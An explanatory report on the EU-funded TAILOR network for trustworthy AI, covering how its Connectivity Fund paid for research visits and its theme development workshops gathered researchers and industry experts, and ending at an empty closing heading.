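# How the TAILOR network connected AI researchers: its Connectivity Fund, theme development workshops and conferences

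## What TAILOR was and why it paid for contact between laboratories

TAILOR (Trustworthy AI Integrating Learning, Optimisation and Reasoning) was a network of European laboratories that worked on the scientific foundations of trustworthy artificial intelligence. It ran from 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2024 with funding from Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme at the time. Fredrik Heintz, an AI researcher at Linköping University in Sweden, coordinated it. Besides doing research, the network put money and effort into helping researchers meet. Its Connectivity Fund paid for research visits and small workshops. Its theme development workshops, which usually lasted a day, brought researchers together with people from one industry. It also held scientific meetings, beginning with a workshop at the European AI conference ECAI in 2020.

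### The ICT-48 call

TAILOR paid for contact between laboratories partly because its funding required it. In July 2019 the European Commission opened a call for proposals, ICT-48, on the premise that Europe had plenty of good AI research but too little of it was connected. CORDIS's *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*, the call text on the Commission's research portal, describes the problem as "fragmented and duplicated efforts". The Commission wanted up to four networks of research centres, at up to about 12 million euros each, and one coordinating project, at up to about 2 million, so that the networks would not each organise the same events and exchanges separately. The French Ministry of Education's *Programme de travail ICT 2018-2020 intégrant les appels 2019/2020* gives the same split, with 48 million for the networks and 2 million for coordination, out of a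 total of 50 million.

Applicants had to explain how they would build strong links among their members, through joint projects, exchange programmes or another mechanism of their choice. They also had to spread new knowledge to AI laboratories outside the network. For that purpose, the Commission allowed but did not require them to pass up to 20 per cent of the EU money they requested to outsiders, as "financial support to third parties". On a grant of 12 million, the limit is 2.4 million.

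The Commission announced the winners in March 2020. Alongside TAILOR it chose HumanE-AI-Net, for AI that enhances human intelligence; AI4Media, for AI in the media sector; and ELISE, for machine learning. The coordinating project was VISION, led by Holger Hoos of Leiden University. *CLAIRE receives broad mandate and funding for shaping "AI made in Europe"*, a press release from the German research centre DFKI, reported that four of the five winning proposals had coordinators from CLAIRE, a European association of AI researchers. It also described the 50 million as seed funding to prepare for much larger investments. In it, Ana Paiva, one of TAILOR's leaders, regretted that the money would reach only part of Europe's AI research community.

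### How large it was, and why the counts differ

More than 130 universities and organisations applied to join TAILOR (Linköping University, 2020). Heintz said in the same source that the organisers chose for quality while trying to cover the range of expertise and the whole of Europe. Many of the groups that did not become partners could still join as network members.

According to TAILOR (2020), the coordinator's slides from the project's first week, the project had 54 partners in 20 countries and a total budget of 12 million euros. The partners comprised 23 core partners, 21 further partners and 10 from industry, including Volkswagen, Bosch, Philips and ABB. The slides also show a little over 60 network members in addition to the partners. By early 2022 there were around 100 such members, bringing the network to some 150 laboratories.

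Sources differ on how many partners TAILOR had. It had 55 at selection, the number given in both Linköping's announcement and *H2020 project TAILOR to build a European network of excellence in AI* (2020), a notice from CRIL, one of the French partners. By September 2020 it had 54, and Heintz (2024) still used that number in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, late in the project. Some partners never updated their pages. CRIL's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI*, for example, lists 55 partners alongside a duration of 2020 to 2024.

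The third figure, 58, is the number of participants on the project's CORDIS page, which lists Linköping separately as coordinator. Five of the 58 are linked third parties, legal entities attached to a partner that work under the grant without having signed it. Subtracting those five and adding Linköping gives 54 again.

Twelve million euros, spread evenly over 54 partners and the planned three years, comes to about 74,000 euros per partner per year, though the real split need not have been even. That would not fund many new research groups. It goes further when used to get people who already have jobs in different laboratories to work together, which is a fair part of the case for spending some of it on visits and meetings.

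### Trustworthy AI, and the three methods

TAILOR took its idea of trustworthiness from the EU's ethics guidelines, which a group of experts presented in April 2019. Heintz belonged to that group. Under the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust: it respects the law, it respects ethical principles and values, and it holds up both technically and in its social setting. Seven requirements spell this out:

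- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

A laboratory can work on some of these more directly than on others. CORDIS's *Paving the way for AI we can trust* describes the network's handbook of terms, which has six dimensions: explainability, safety, fairness, accountability, privacy and sustainability. They match the official list fairly well, except that human agency and oversight has no dimension of its own. TAILOR's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap* covers it under research on systems that decide for themselves how to act, and calls for human oversight and for behaviour that people can verify.

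The other half of TAILOR's title names three families of methods. KU Leuven's *TAILOR* reproduces the project's own broad definitions of them. Learning means fitting a model to data, and covers all machine learning, from deep neural networks to decision trees. Optimisation means searching for the best solution under constraints, whether the quantities vary smoothly or the choices are separate, as in a timetable. Reasoning means drawing conclusions from explicit knowledge. It includes deduction, generalising from cases and inferring the most likely explanation. These categories overlap. Gradient methods, for instance, appear under optimisation, but people also use them to train neural networks.

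An invented example shows how one system can need all three. A medical supplier has ten orders to deliver one morning and two vans, but only van A is refrigerated.

- **Learning.** From records of past trips, a model predicts that the drive to the hospital takes 40 minutes at eight o'clock and 25 minutes at ten.
- **Reasoning.** The system has a rule that vaccines must stay cold, and it has the fact that order 7 contains vaccines. It concludes that order 7 must travel in van A, however few vaccine deliveries the old records contain.
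- **Optimisation.** Ten orders can go into two vans in 1,024 ways. The conclusion about order 7 leaves 512, each with many possible sequences of stops, and the system searches these for the plan with the least driving.

If the dispatcher asks why order 7 is in van A, the rule and the fact explain it. A purely statistical model's choice would have been hard to explain, and the model might have put the vaccines in the warm van because that was quicker.

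TAILOR's scientific bet was that building the three programs for this together works better than writing them separately and running them in turn. For example, a model trained only to predict travel times accurately treats a five-minute error the same on every road, although the error does harm only where it changes the route. A model trained on the quality of the resulting plan can reduce errors on the roads that affect the route. Researchers call this approach "predict and optimise", and the roadmap cites it as a sign that learners and solvers need tight integration to perform well. The roadmap lists logistics, large-scale scheduling, energy distribution and robotics among the industrial uses that should benefit.

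### Communities that worked apart

The people who knew these methods mostly did not work with each other. ZHAW, a Swiss university involved in the project, calls machine reasoning, machine learning and optimisation "mostly-disjoint communities" on its *TAILOR* page. Leiden University's *TAILOR* says that learning needs large amounts of data, which are not always available, and tends to produce opaque models that explain little and do not suit complex reasoning. Reasoning systems, it says, are easier to inspect, but people have to supply their knowledge, which is hard to write down and harder to acquire. According to the same page, each community had given outsiders the impression that its own method would be enough.

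This diagnosis comes from the project and its partners, who had a grant to justify, and they describe the separation without measuring it. A simple baseline would have been the share of papers in 2020 whose authors came from two of the three fields, which could then have been compared with the share in 2024.

The strength of the claim also varies. The project's objective on CORDIS says that integrating the three methods is "the only way" to achieve trustworthy AI. In April 2024 Heintz told an audience that trustworthy AI would "most likely" require combining data-driven learning with knowledge-driven reasoning. The field had changed in the meantime, and the roadmap's first version already needed a section on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, because they had not been prominent when the applicants wrote the proposal. Even the weaker claim supports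 contact between laboratories, since researchers who want to find out whether integration helps still need people who know both learning and reasoning.

TAILOR had four instruments for closing the gap:

1. **A roadmap** setting out research priorities for trustworthy AI up to 2030.
2. **Five basic research programmes.** Two dealt with the general questions, namely trustworthiness itself and how to combine the three methods. The other three took those questions into particular settings: systems that act on their own, systems that deal with people and with other systems, and tools that let non-experts build AI.
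3. **The Connectivity Fund**, to bring in the wider AI community.
4. **Network collaboration**, which covered research exchanges, training and joint supervision of doctoral students.

Of TAILOR's instruments, the Connectivity Fund was the one most deliberately aimed at researchers outside the network. According to the project's objectives on CORDIS, it was meant to let the network grow and to help more research groups raise their scientific level. If the 54 partners had worked only with each other, they would have formed another separate community, despite their number.

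### The pandemic and the extra year

TAILOR was meant to move researchers between laboratories, but it started in September 2020, when Covid restrictions kept them from travelling. The partners held no project meetings in person in the first 18 months, according to CORDIS's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI*, the official report for the period to the end of February 2022. They worked through digital tools instead.

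TAILOR and its co-organisers still held three theme development workshops in those months, on the public sector, mobility and healthcare, but a long stay in another laboratory is harder to move online. According to the report, the Connectivity Fund was expected to be "even more attractive" in the next period if the pandemic did not return, which suggests that take-up had been slow.

The same report lists more than 100 scientific articles by month 18, over 50 of them in venues it ranks as A-level. More than 14 had authors from two or more partners, which is roughly one in seven, though all of these figures are minimums. That looks low for a project meant to connect laboratories, but papers take a long time, and some of these must have been started before the grant began. Joint papers are also weak evidence that TAILOR introduced their authors, because many of the partners already knew each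 other through CLAIRE.

TAILOR was planned to run for 36 months and end on 31 August 2023, the date given in ASSETs+'s *TAILOR project* (2020), but it ran for 48 months. Two partners' records, CNR-ILC's *TAILOR* (2023) and Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *TAILOR*, give the end date as 31 August 2024. That date fits the schedule in TAILOR's *Handbook on Trustworthy AI*, which has a second version due in month 46. Leiden's page gives 2022 to 2026, but both years are wrong. The partners' records give no reason for the extra year. Lost travel time is the obvious explanation, but this is a guess.

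### The three tools side by side

The table draws on TAILOR's *Visit AI Labs across Europe*, the fund's page for applicants; CLAIRE's description of the theme development workshops; and the coordinator's slides for the first scientific workshop. For the two kinds of meeting, the payment column lists the organisers, whose budgets probably funded them.

| Tool | Whom it connects | For how long | Who pays | What should come out |
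|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity Fund | TAILOR labs and non-TAILOR labs | Visits of 1 to 12 months; also workshops | The fund; at workshops, only for people from non-TAILOR labs | Experience for young researchers, outside expertise for the network, links to other AI initiatives |
| Theme development workshops | AI researchers and people from one industry or field | Usually one day | The organisers: TAILOR, HumanE-AI-Net, VISION and CLAIRE | Shared research priorities, and groups to pursue them afterwards |
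| Scientific meetings | Researchers in learning, optimisation and reasoning | Two days for the first, in September 2020 | TAILOR as organiser | Discussion of new results across the three fields, and published papers |

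## Research visits and small workshops: how the Connectivity Fund worked

Every research visit or workshop that the Connectivity Fund paid for had to connect a TAILOR lab with a lab outside TAILOR.

### From application to visit

Applicants first had to qualify as European AI researchers, which TAILOR's call defined as people living in Europe and active in AI. Most would show this activity through their publications. Work on AI research projects also counted, which helped doctoral students who had not published much yet. The call set no condition on nationality, degree or type of post.

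Applicants needed a research idea and an invitation letter from the lab they wanted to visit. Hosts therefore did some of the selecting before TAILOR saw an application, since a host who signed a letter had presumably read the plan and thought the visit worthwhile. The requirement also favoured people who already knew someone at the host lab. Those who didn't could in principle have used SubSift, a TAILOR search tool. According to the Intelligent Systems Laboratory at Bristol, the first version compared any piece of text with the publications of people in the project and returned the closest matches. TAILOR used it to introduce people at its conferences and a summer school. It is unknown whether any applicant found a host through SubSift.

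Applications closed three times a year, on 15 March, 15 July and 15 November, according to the European Commission's *Call for applications*. A scientific board then selected among them. The call described the fund's aims but gave no scores or weights, so applicants could not tell how the board would weigh one aim against another.

The 2022 rounds moved quickly. AI4Europe's *NEW PROJECTS FUNDED BY TAILOR CONNECTIVITY FUND* (2022), a notice on an online platform for European AI researchers, reports that the fund gave money to a batch of projects on 15 April. If these came from the March deadline, as the dates suggest, selection took a month. The next deadline was 15 July, for visits and workshops starting on 1 September or later. A doctoral student who began looking for a host in May could therefore be working in the new lab in September. But if the board again took a month to decide, applicants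 starting on 1 September had only about two weeks to find housing after hearing in mid-August.

### Which visits qualified

There are four ways to pair a home lab with a host lab, and the fund accepted two of them.

| Home lab | Host lab | Could the fund pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-TAILOR | TAILOR | Yes |
| TAILOR | Non-TAILOR | Yes |
| TAILOR | TAILOR | No, because the visit stays inside the network |
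| Non-TAILOR | Non-TAILOR | No, because the visit does not involve the network |

The rule concerned network membership, not country, so the fund's first award could pay for a trip from one Swiss institution to another.

It is less clear what counted as a TAILOR lab, because the network had members as well as partners. The project's report to the EU, on CORDIS, describes the fund as "available to all partners and network members", but the call described it as open to all European AI researchers. Taken literally, the report's wording excludes researchers outside the network, whom the call included.

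The first award helps reconcile the two. It went to a doctoral student at ZHAW in Switzerland, and ZHAW's *TAILOR Scholarship for Mohammadreza Amirian* states that ZHAW was a network member and not a partner. The host was EPFL in Lausanne, almost certainly the Lausanne institution that CORDIS's *AI systems made safe, transparent and reliable* lists as a participant. If members had counted as TAILOR labs, this visit would have fallen in the third row of the table and the fund could not have paid for it. So at that point a "TAILOR lab" seems to have meant a partner, and network members applied as outsiders. On that reading, the report is incomplete but not wrong, because partners could apply to visit outside labs and members could apply to visit TAILOR labs. The report leaves out researchers with no tie to TAILOR.

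One award is weak evidence of how the board interpreted its rules, and the board may have interpreted them differently later. But the interpretation matters for judging the fund because, if members counted as outsiders, the fund could have met its main condition while spending all its money on labs already in the network.

### What a visit was for

The call listed three aims for visits. "Scientific step-up" meant that a young researcher gained experience and recognition by working in an excellent lab. "Scientific influx" meant bringing expertise into TAILOR from outside, and "scientific alliance" meant aligning TAILOR with other European AI initiatives.

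The three aims did not have equal weight. Under the call, visits were to achieve a step-up and "ideally" one or both of the other aims. This ranking matters because the aims can favour different people. A student from a lab with little experience of, say, automated reasoning could gain a lot from three months in a leading reasoning group, but may add little to what the group already has. A senior specialist from a strong outside lab brings plenty and doesn't need the recognition. Going by the wording, the board should have preferred the student.

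Influx can also happen when someone from a TAILOR lab goes outside the network, learns a method and brings it back, which is roughly what happened in the Delft visit described below.

### Workshops

Either a TAILOR or a non-TAILOR lab could host a workshop, but the fund could pay only for attendees from outside TAILOR. If 15 people came from TAILOR labs and 10 from elsewhere, the fund could pay for the ten, whichever kind of lab hosted. The other fifteen needed another source of money, such as their own share of the TAILOR grant. A researcher at a TAILOR lab could get money from the fund for a six-month visit but not for a two-day workshop.

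The rule kept partners from using the fund for their own project meetings, and a workshop with no outside participants could not claim any money. Separately, the call required workshops to "explicitly" bring the two groups together.

The main aim of the workshops was exchange with AI researchers worldwide on big challenges in the field. A workshop could instead build links with other European initiatives or provide "a swift and coordinated reaction to unexpected developments". Three application deadlines a year did not suit that last aim. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two weeks after the November deadline. Unless the board also took urgent applications between rounds, a group that wanted to hold a workshop about it would have had to wait until 15 March to apply. If the gap between deadline and workshop was the same as in the summer of 2022, the group could not have met until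 early May.

The announcements of the fund's rounds mention workshops but do not name any, so it is unclear whether the workshop funding was used much. The known awards are all for visits.

### Two visits across the border

Mohammadreza Amirian, a doctoral student in computer vision, went from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) to EPFL for three months. His host, Martin Jaggi's group, worked on transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, which researchers were then adapting to images. Image classifiers often make mistakes when an object appears at an unusual angle or size. One remedy is to build the network so that turning the picture turns its internal features in the same way, a property called equivariance. Such a network does not need to see every object at every angle during training, so it should learn from fewer examples and behave more predictably.

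Others had already built a transformer that was equivariant to rotation, and Amirian planned to extend this to shifts and changes of scale. ZHAW's record dates the project from October 2021 to March 2022 and marks it as complete. It sets out the plan in some detail but lists no results, so the visit shows what the board would fund but not what the money achieved. The fund's first project began more than a year after TAILOR did, while the pandemic still restricted travel.

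In October 2022, TU Delft announced that TAILOR would pay for doctoral student Julian Schumann to spend two months with Gustav Markkula's group at the University of Leeds, studying how self-driving cars can predict what people will do in traffic (*Julian Schumann awarded funding from Trustworthy AI network*, 2022). TU Delft didn't say which TAILOR fund paid, but a trip from a partner to a lab outside the network would fit the Connectivity Fund, and the date would fit the July round.

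Seven months later, Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) published a joint paper, *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic*, on how drivers decide whether to cross in front of an oncoming car or wait for it to pass. Most programs that predict this choice learn from data, and they can fail in rare and dangerous cases. Markkula's group had a model built instead from theories of how people perceive, decide and move. It was designed to explain behaviour, and it was far too slow to train on most datasets.

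The joint team made the model roughly 10,000 times faster and adapted it to real road layouts. They tested it with a benchmark Schumann had developed earlier, using two driving-simulator datasets and one dataset of drone recordings of roundabouts. They used random splits of the data and also ran a harder test on the least intuitive decisions, which were the smallest gaps drivers took and the largest they refused. The model matched or beat established data-driven predictors on several of the datasets, although it could handle only two vehicles at a time.

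The paper combines a model from Leeds with a benchmark from Delft, and three of its authors worked at Delft and two at Leeds. This is close to what "influx" meant in the call. But the evidence linking the paper to the visit is circumstantial. The acknowledgement credits TAILOR with partial support, but Delft, as a partner, also had its own TAILOR money. The acknowledgement also credits a British research council. The two groups might have written the paper over video calls without the visit, though two months in the same building may have helped.

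### The other fund: a visit to Eindhoven

TAILOR also ran a Collaboration Exchange Fund, which is easy to confuse with the Connectivity Fund. The exchange fund paid for Branislav Pecher, a doctoral student at the Slovak research institute KInIT, to spend three months in 2023 with Joaquin Vanschoren's machine learning group in Eindhoven.

Pecher's *Research Visit at the Eindhoven University of Technology* describes a visitor's daily work in unusual detail. The project concerned few-shot learning, in which a model must adapt to a new task from a handful of examples, so the choice of examples matters a great deal. Pecher and the Eindhoven group first compared existing methods of choosing examples with random selection. The methods improved performance by about 2% on average, but the best one changed from dataset to dataset. The group then searched for combinations of methods and found one that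 worked across all the models and datasets they tried. It selects examples near the boundary between classes and, among those, prefers the ones that are easiest to learn. This added another 1 to 2%, though Pecher notes that they used only a few datasets. The group was still extending the work after the visit and planned to submit a joint paper to ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

All of this could also appear in a Connectivity Fund report. The two funds probably differed in who could go where. *TAILOR is one of the four H2020 ICT-48 European networks*, a page from the Italian partner FBK, lists research exchanges among the network's collaboration activities, separately from the Connectivity Fund. TAILOR's page for the team in charge of those activities also mentions exchanges of doctoral students and staff, under the heading of collaboration between network partners. Most likely,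 the Collaboration Exchange Fund paid for visits within the network, which the Connectivity Fund did not cover. However, neither page names the Collaboration Exchange Fund, and its full rules are not available to confirm this.

If that reading is right, someone at a partner lab could get support to visit almost any AI lab in Europe, but which fund they had to apply to depended on the host.

### How big it was, and when it closed

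The fund's total budget, number of awards and acceptance rate could not be found in the call, the announcements of rounds or the report to the EU. The only guide to the budget is the ICT-48 cap on money for outsiders, about 2.4 million euros, and the fund may have had much less. TAILOR kept a list of funded projects on its website. Counting the entries would give the number of awards, but calculating the acceptance rate would also require the number of applicants.

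The last deadline was 30 April 2024, according to AI4Europe's *TAILOR Connectivity fund*. This departed from the usual calendar, probably because the project ended on 31 August. Under the 2022 timetable, a July round would have funded visits from 1 September, a day too late. If the April applicants also waited about seven weeks, they could start in mid-June and stay for at most eleven weeks, unless TAILOR let visits run past the end of the grant.

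Later EU networks have also funded research visits. A 2025 call from the ENFIELD network offered stays of three to six months and excluded researchers from ENFIELD's partner organisations, according to *Exchange Scheme Third Call for Proposals*, a notice from the Ukrainian medical university TDMU. This is stricter than TAILOR's rule, since nobody at a partner lab could use the scheme to visit another lab. ELIAS, a network for AI and sustainability, also gives mobility grants. *ELIAS Mobility Grant for a research visit @ the University of Oxford!* (Orvalho, 2026) describes a visit funded by one of these grants, for work on checking the behaviour of robots that use language models.

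### Whether such visits work

The best available evidence comes from a much larger scheme run by COST, a European association that funds networks of researchers, usually for four years. These networks pay for short visits among their participants. In 2019 there were 2,055 visits across 294 networks, or about seven per network. COST commissioned the consultancy Technopolis to find out what the visits achieve, and *Impact Assessment Study on Short-Term Mobility* (Strähle, Stalla and Biela, 2022) reports the results.

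COST first drew about 235 visits, more or less at random, from those between mid-2017 and mid-2021. The consultants then picked 44 of these to get a good spread of visit lengths, countries, disciplines, ages and genders. They read the documents, ran a short survey and interviewed visitors and 15 hosts.

The visitors reported new skills, joint papers, new research projects and joint grant applications. Some hosts also gained, for instance by recruiting students or sharing data. Most visits centred on doing research together, and fewer on passing on a method or getting to know people. Visitors liked the light paperwork. The consultants also concluded that visits are most useful early in a network's life, while its working groups can still use the results and build on the contacts. This conclusion is awkward for TAILOR, whose fund made its first award in the second year and was still taking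 applications four months before the end.

These findings don't apply directly to the Connectivity Fund, for two reasons. Twenty of the 44 visits lasted less than ten days, whereas TAILOR required at least a month. And COST's visitors had to go to another country within their own network, while TAILOR's had to leave or enter the network but could stay in their own country. The COST study is therefore better evidence about a scheme like the Collaboration Exchange Fund.

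A more serious problem is that Strähle and colleagues had no comparison group. Their study, which they call explorative, shows fairly well what can come out of a visit, but not how much of that would have happened anyway. People who win a grant to visit a lab tend to be ambitious, and they have a host who already wants to work with them. Many such pairs would write a paper together without the grant. Visitors can't reliably tell an interviewer what they would have done otherwise, and few will say that a funded trip wasn't worthwhile. Pecher's account is no doubt sincere, but it has the same limits.

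A better test would compare the visitors with applicants whom the board only just rejected. If 12 of 30 funded pairs and 9 of 30 rejected pairs published together within two years, the fund would appear responsible for 12 collaborations based on self-reports, but only three based on the comparison. With groups this small, even those three could easily be due to chance, so a fund like TAILOR's might have to pool its records with those of similar schemes to reach a firm conclusion. It would also have to keep its list of rejected applicants, with the board's scores, after the project closes.

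## Theme development workshops: setting research priorities with industry

A theme development workshop gathered several dozen people to work out what AI research an industry needed, whereas the Connectivity Fund linked laboratories through individual visits. According to CLAIRE's *Theme Development Workshops*, the workshops were also meant to create structures for people to keep working together afterwards.

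### Origins with the European Space Agency

The format grew out of CLAIRE's work with the European Space Agency (ESA). In early 2019 the two invited a small group of scientists and AI specialists to ESA's Earth observation centre in Italy. Satellites were producing over 150 terabytes of data a day, according to ESA's *Working towards AI and Earth observation* (2019), and ESA hoped AI would help it get more out of them. That September ESA and CLAIRE founded a special interest group on space. One of its tasks, according to CLAIRE's *AI Special Interest Group on Space*, was to find themes for joint work that ESA and other funders could pay for. In 2020 CLAIRE and ESA held two workshops related to Earth observation and climate change, which CLAIRE counts as the first theme development workshops.

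The workshop format may have reached the EU networks through Holger Hoos, who belonged to the space group and also led VISION, the coordinating project. According to VISION's list of documents on CORDIS, the project wrote a template with best practices so that each network could run such workshops in its own area.

ESA helped to organise the original 2020 workshops and also had a research budget, so a good theme could go straight to a possible funder. This was hard to copy because TAILOR and its co-organisers mostly had money for work they had already promised to do. The European Commission made the decisions about the next round of EU research, and the workshops' findings had to reach it in writing, mainly through TAILOR's roadmap.

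### Who ran the series

In December 2020 the leaders of TAILOR, VISION, HumanE-AI-Net and CLAIRE agreed to hold a joint series of workshops from 2021. Announcements usually presented VISION as the organiser and the other three as its close partners. The University of Regensburg's *AI for Future Healthcare*, for example, introduces the healthcare workshop as a VISION event.

The lead varied between workshops. TAILOR states in the roadmap that it led the first three, and DFKI's *Leading European Stakeholders Discussed Aspects of AI for Future Manufacturing* credits it with leading the fourth. VISION led the workshop on bias and disinformation, which AI4Media helped to organise. According to AI-on-Demand Platform's *Second cross-cutting Theme Development Workshop* (2023), the organisers by September 2023 were VISION, six EU networks, CLAIRE and the machine learning researchers' association ELLIS.

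The projects also shared staff and institutions. DFKI worked for both TAILOR and VISION and lists several of the workshop reports under both. Crediting all seven workshops to each project would count most of the work twice.

### From a sector to a report

The announcements and reports show much the same procedure each time:

1. The organisers chose a sector, such as healthcare, or a theme that cuts across sectors, such as bias.
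2. They formed a committee. For manufacturing, it had academic and industrial members from each of the organising partners.
3. The committee drew up topics for small-group discussion and invited experts. For at least two workshops, it also published an online form on which anyone could suggest more topics.
4. On the day, a few speakers gave short talks to everyone.
5. Participants split into parallel breakout sessions, where each group looked for the main challenges in its topic and made recommendations.
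6. Each group presented its findings to the full meeting.
7. The organisers published a report, and TAILOR's editors drew on it for the roadmap.

The early workshops were held online because of the pandemic, and the organisers kept that format even after people could travel again, holding the last workshop on Zoom in September 2023. Someone working in a factory could attend cheaply, but meeting online meant losing much of the informal contact that a network might want from a meeting.

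### One day in manufacturing

The workshop on manufacturing took place on 10 May 2022. It ran from 9:00 to 17:30, according to *ICT-48 Theme Development Workshop*, the programme published by RICAIP, a research centre for industrial production. Each half of the day had two short talks, 90 minutes of parallel breakouts and an hour of reports to the full meeting. The four talks took 65 minutes in total. Most of the time not spent on talks, breakouts or reports went on breaks and a closing session.

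The programme has two lists of seven breakout topics, which fits two rounds of seven parallel groups. The topics ranged from the very broad "Trustworthy AI in Future Manufacturing" to the narrow, with one group that was to discuss how operators can find the best combination of parts before assembling them. Other topics included what happens to an AI system when a factory installs new sensors, how psychology could improve data labelling, and whether small companies can use AI at all.

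According to DFKI, all fourteen sessions ran, with 77 participants from 20 countries: 41 from academia, 33 from industry and three from elsewhere. If everyone joined one group in each round, groups averaged 11 people, about six from academia and five from industry. Each person could then speak for about eight minutes in a 90-minute session and talk with up to 20 others across the two rounds.

The groups had much less time for their reports. Two hours for fourteen topics gave each group just over eight and a half minutes, including questions and the change of speaker. That is enough to present three or four points and answer a question or two, but too short to explain a disagreement properly or to work out whether one topic matters more than the other thirteen. Since the sessions ran in parallel, a participant could attend at most two and knew the rest only from these short summaries.

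The timetable had no slot for comparing or ranking the topics, and the last 45 minutes were for closing and socialising. A day organised this way can produce fourteen lists of challenges, but someone has to decide later which challenges to fund first, and the people from industry may not take part in that decision. If the organisers had run eight topics instead of fourteen, each group could have reported for ten minutes within the same two hours, leaving 40 minutes to debate the ranking.

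The organisers seem to have preferred breadth. Although the workshop had fourteen sessions, DFKI noted that more topics deserved attention at future workshops. The programme for the trusted AI workshop sixteen months later, AI4Media's *Trusted AI*, has the same timetable to the minute and again lists fourteen topics.

### The seven workshops

| Theme | Date | Lead, where known | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
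| Public sector | 7 and 9 September 2021 | TAILOR | 18 pages, November 2021 |
| Mobility | 28 October 2021 | TAILOR | 18 pages, January 2022 |
| Healthcare | 16 December 2021 | TAILOR | 28 pages, January 2022 |
| Manufacturing | 10 May 2022 | TAILOR | Planned; date unknown |
| Bias and disinformation | 18 May 2022 | VISION | 23 pages, November 2022 |
| Energy and sustainability | 23 February 2023 | Unknown | September 2023 |
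| Trusted AI | 13 September 2023 | Unknown | Unknown |

Two workshops took place in May 2022, although CLAIRE's list dates them to May 2021. The list must be wrong, because the manufacturing workshop was the fourth in the series and the first took place in September 2021. The public sector workshop was the only one spread over two days. According to CLAIRE's *TDW I*, it ran from 9:00 to 13:30 each day, so it was about as long as the others.

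Balzert-Walter, Bomhof and colleagues (2021) wrote the full report on the public sector, *Report on the key findings from the Theme Development Workshop*. Three more reports followed under the same main title: Balzert-Walter, Kiefer and Slusallek (2022) on mobility, Kiefer, Hoppstädter and Slusallek (2022) on healthcare, and Kiefer, Hoppstädter and colleagues (2022) on bias and disinformation. Later reports took longer to appear. The healthcare report came out the month after its workshop, and the bias report about six months after. The energy report took nearly seven months, judging by the announcement in AI-on-Demand Platform's *Report from TDW "AI for Future Energy & Sustainability"* (2023).

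### What the experts asked for

The first three workshops brought together 180 experts, an average of 60 each. TAILOR does not give attendance figures for each workshop in the roadmap, but it summarises each one's findings at some length.

Much of the discussion about the public sector concerned how a public body could show that its systems deserve trust. The experts thought certification was crucial for public acceptance and proposed a register of the algorithms that authorities use. They wanted people to be able to intervene at any time, and users to know when a system is working outside its limits. They also asked, without making a recommendation, whether an independent institution could guarantee the safety of AI systems and whether it should be local, national or European.

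Some of the experts' points came from experience of public administrations. Departments often keep their data to themselves, so a system may learn from incomplete and biased data. Administrations also want to see the code they rely on, while suppliers want to protect it. The experts suggested opening all or part of the code, either to everyone or only to the administration, and deciding for each project how to balance openness and protection.

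The healthcare findings are more technical. In genomics, the experts accepted opaque models for research but wanted fully explainable ones in clinical practice. They asked researchers to also collect negative results from clinical experiments, because training only on successes skews a model. They warned against treating every bias as a fault, since some reflect biology. Haemophilia, for instance, mostly affects men, so a model that predicted it equally often in women would be wrong.

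The experts spent a good deal of time on federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. They distinguished between training across a few hospitals with powerful computers that are always online and training across thousands of watches and phones that connect now and then. People who wear their watches all day supply more data than people who don't, which can skew the model. If the devices have deleted their data by the time training finishes, it is also hard to check how good the model is. The experts suggested letting devices contribute at different times to deal with dropouts, but the summary includes no solution for the deleted data.

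Healthcare also gave some support to combining learning with reasoning, the main scientific idea TAILOR was set up to study. Rare diseases have few patients, so a model that relies on data alone has little to learn from. The experts thought that adding existing biomedical knowledge could partly make up for the lack of data.

The abstracts of both reports mention "some initial ideas for follow-up activities and further collaborations" but do not name them. The same sentence appears in the abstracts on mobility and on bias, and in the announcement of the energy report, so it looks like part of a template. The roadmap's summaries contain proposals that somebody could have taken up, such as the algorithm register or a binding legal framework for federated learning, but they don't specify who would do it. They also don't mention any group that continued to meet, although creating such groups was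 half the purpose of the format.

### From the workshops to the roadmap

TAILOR's editors first tried to collect material for the roadmap by sending a questionnaire to the leaders of the project's research and innovation teams, but they got too few answers to build on. They then held a workshop with each of the five research teams and added the results of the first three theme development workshops, as the project had planned from the start. The University of Bologna and the French institute Inria did most of the writing.

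More than 80 people discussed the draft roadmap at a meeting in February 2022. TAILOR then asked for written comments only from people at organisations in its network, according to AI-on-Demand Platform's *CONTRIBUTE TO THE ROADMAP FOR TRUSTWORTHY AI 2020-2030* (2022). Other AI initiatives would be able to comment on the second version. A speaker at the healthcare workshop, such as a hospital manager, therefore had no formal way to object to errors in the draft if their organisation was outside the network.

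The workshops have their own chapter in the draft, and one of their findings can also be traced to the recommendations at the end, which a busy official is most likely to read. The public sector experts said that fairness, accountability and transparency all depend on context, and that developers should study an AI system in its "socio-technical context", meaning together with the people and institutions around it. The recommendations open with much the same point about a similar list of qualities, and they use the same phrase.

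This is a plausible trace but not a strong one. The phrase was already common among people who study technology and society, so the editors could have got it elsewhere. It also appears in the introduction to the recommendations but in none of the twelve.

Those twelve look more like the work of the research teams. Three concern AutoAI (tools that automate the building of AI systems), the subject of one of TAILOR's five research programmes. The mobility experts asked for simpler tools for people outside computer science, but the summaries of the other two workshops barely mention the subject. The algorithm register, certification and federated learning are missing from the recommendations. Some of these omissions are reasonable, since a register is a job for governments and TAILOR was writing about research. But federated learning is a research topic, and the healthcare workshop had described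 its open problems in detail.

The later workshops are harder to trace. TAILOR presented the roadmap to the public in October 2022, when *The TAILOR roadmap for trustworthy AI* (Törneholm, 2022) described it as a guide for research funders and decision-makers. The draft covers only the first three workshops and leaves detailed priorities and timing to a second version, which was to draw on further workshops. Yet *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap 2022-2030* (AI-on-Demand Platform, 2024), a notice from more than three months after the project ended, still presents the first version. The notice may reuse old text, but it gives no sign that the other four workshops contributed to the roadmap.

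The theme development workshops may have influenced the EU networks' joint research agenda. TAILOR and ELISE, the machine learning network, led work on the agenda with support from VISION, according to CORDIS. The 2024 edition names nine research challenges, according to the European Commission, but it is unknown whether any of them came from a workshop.

### Did the organisers learn anything new?

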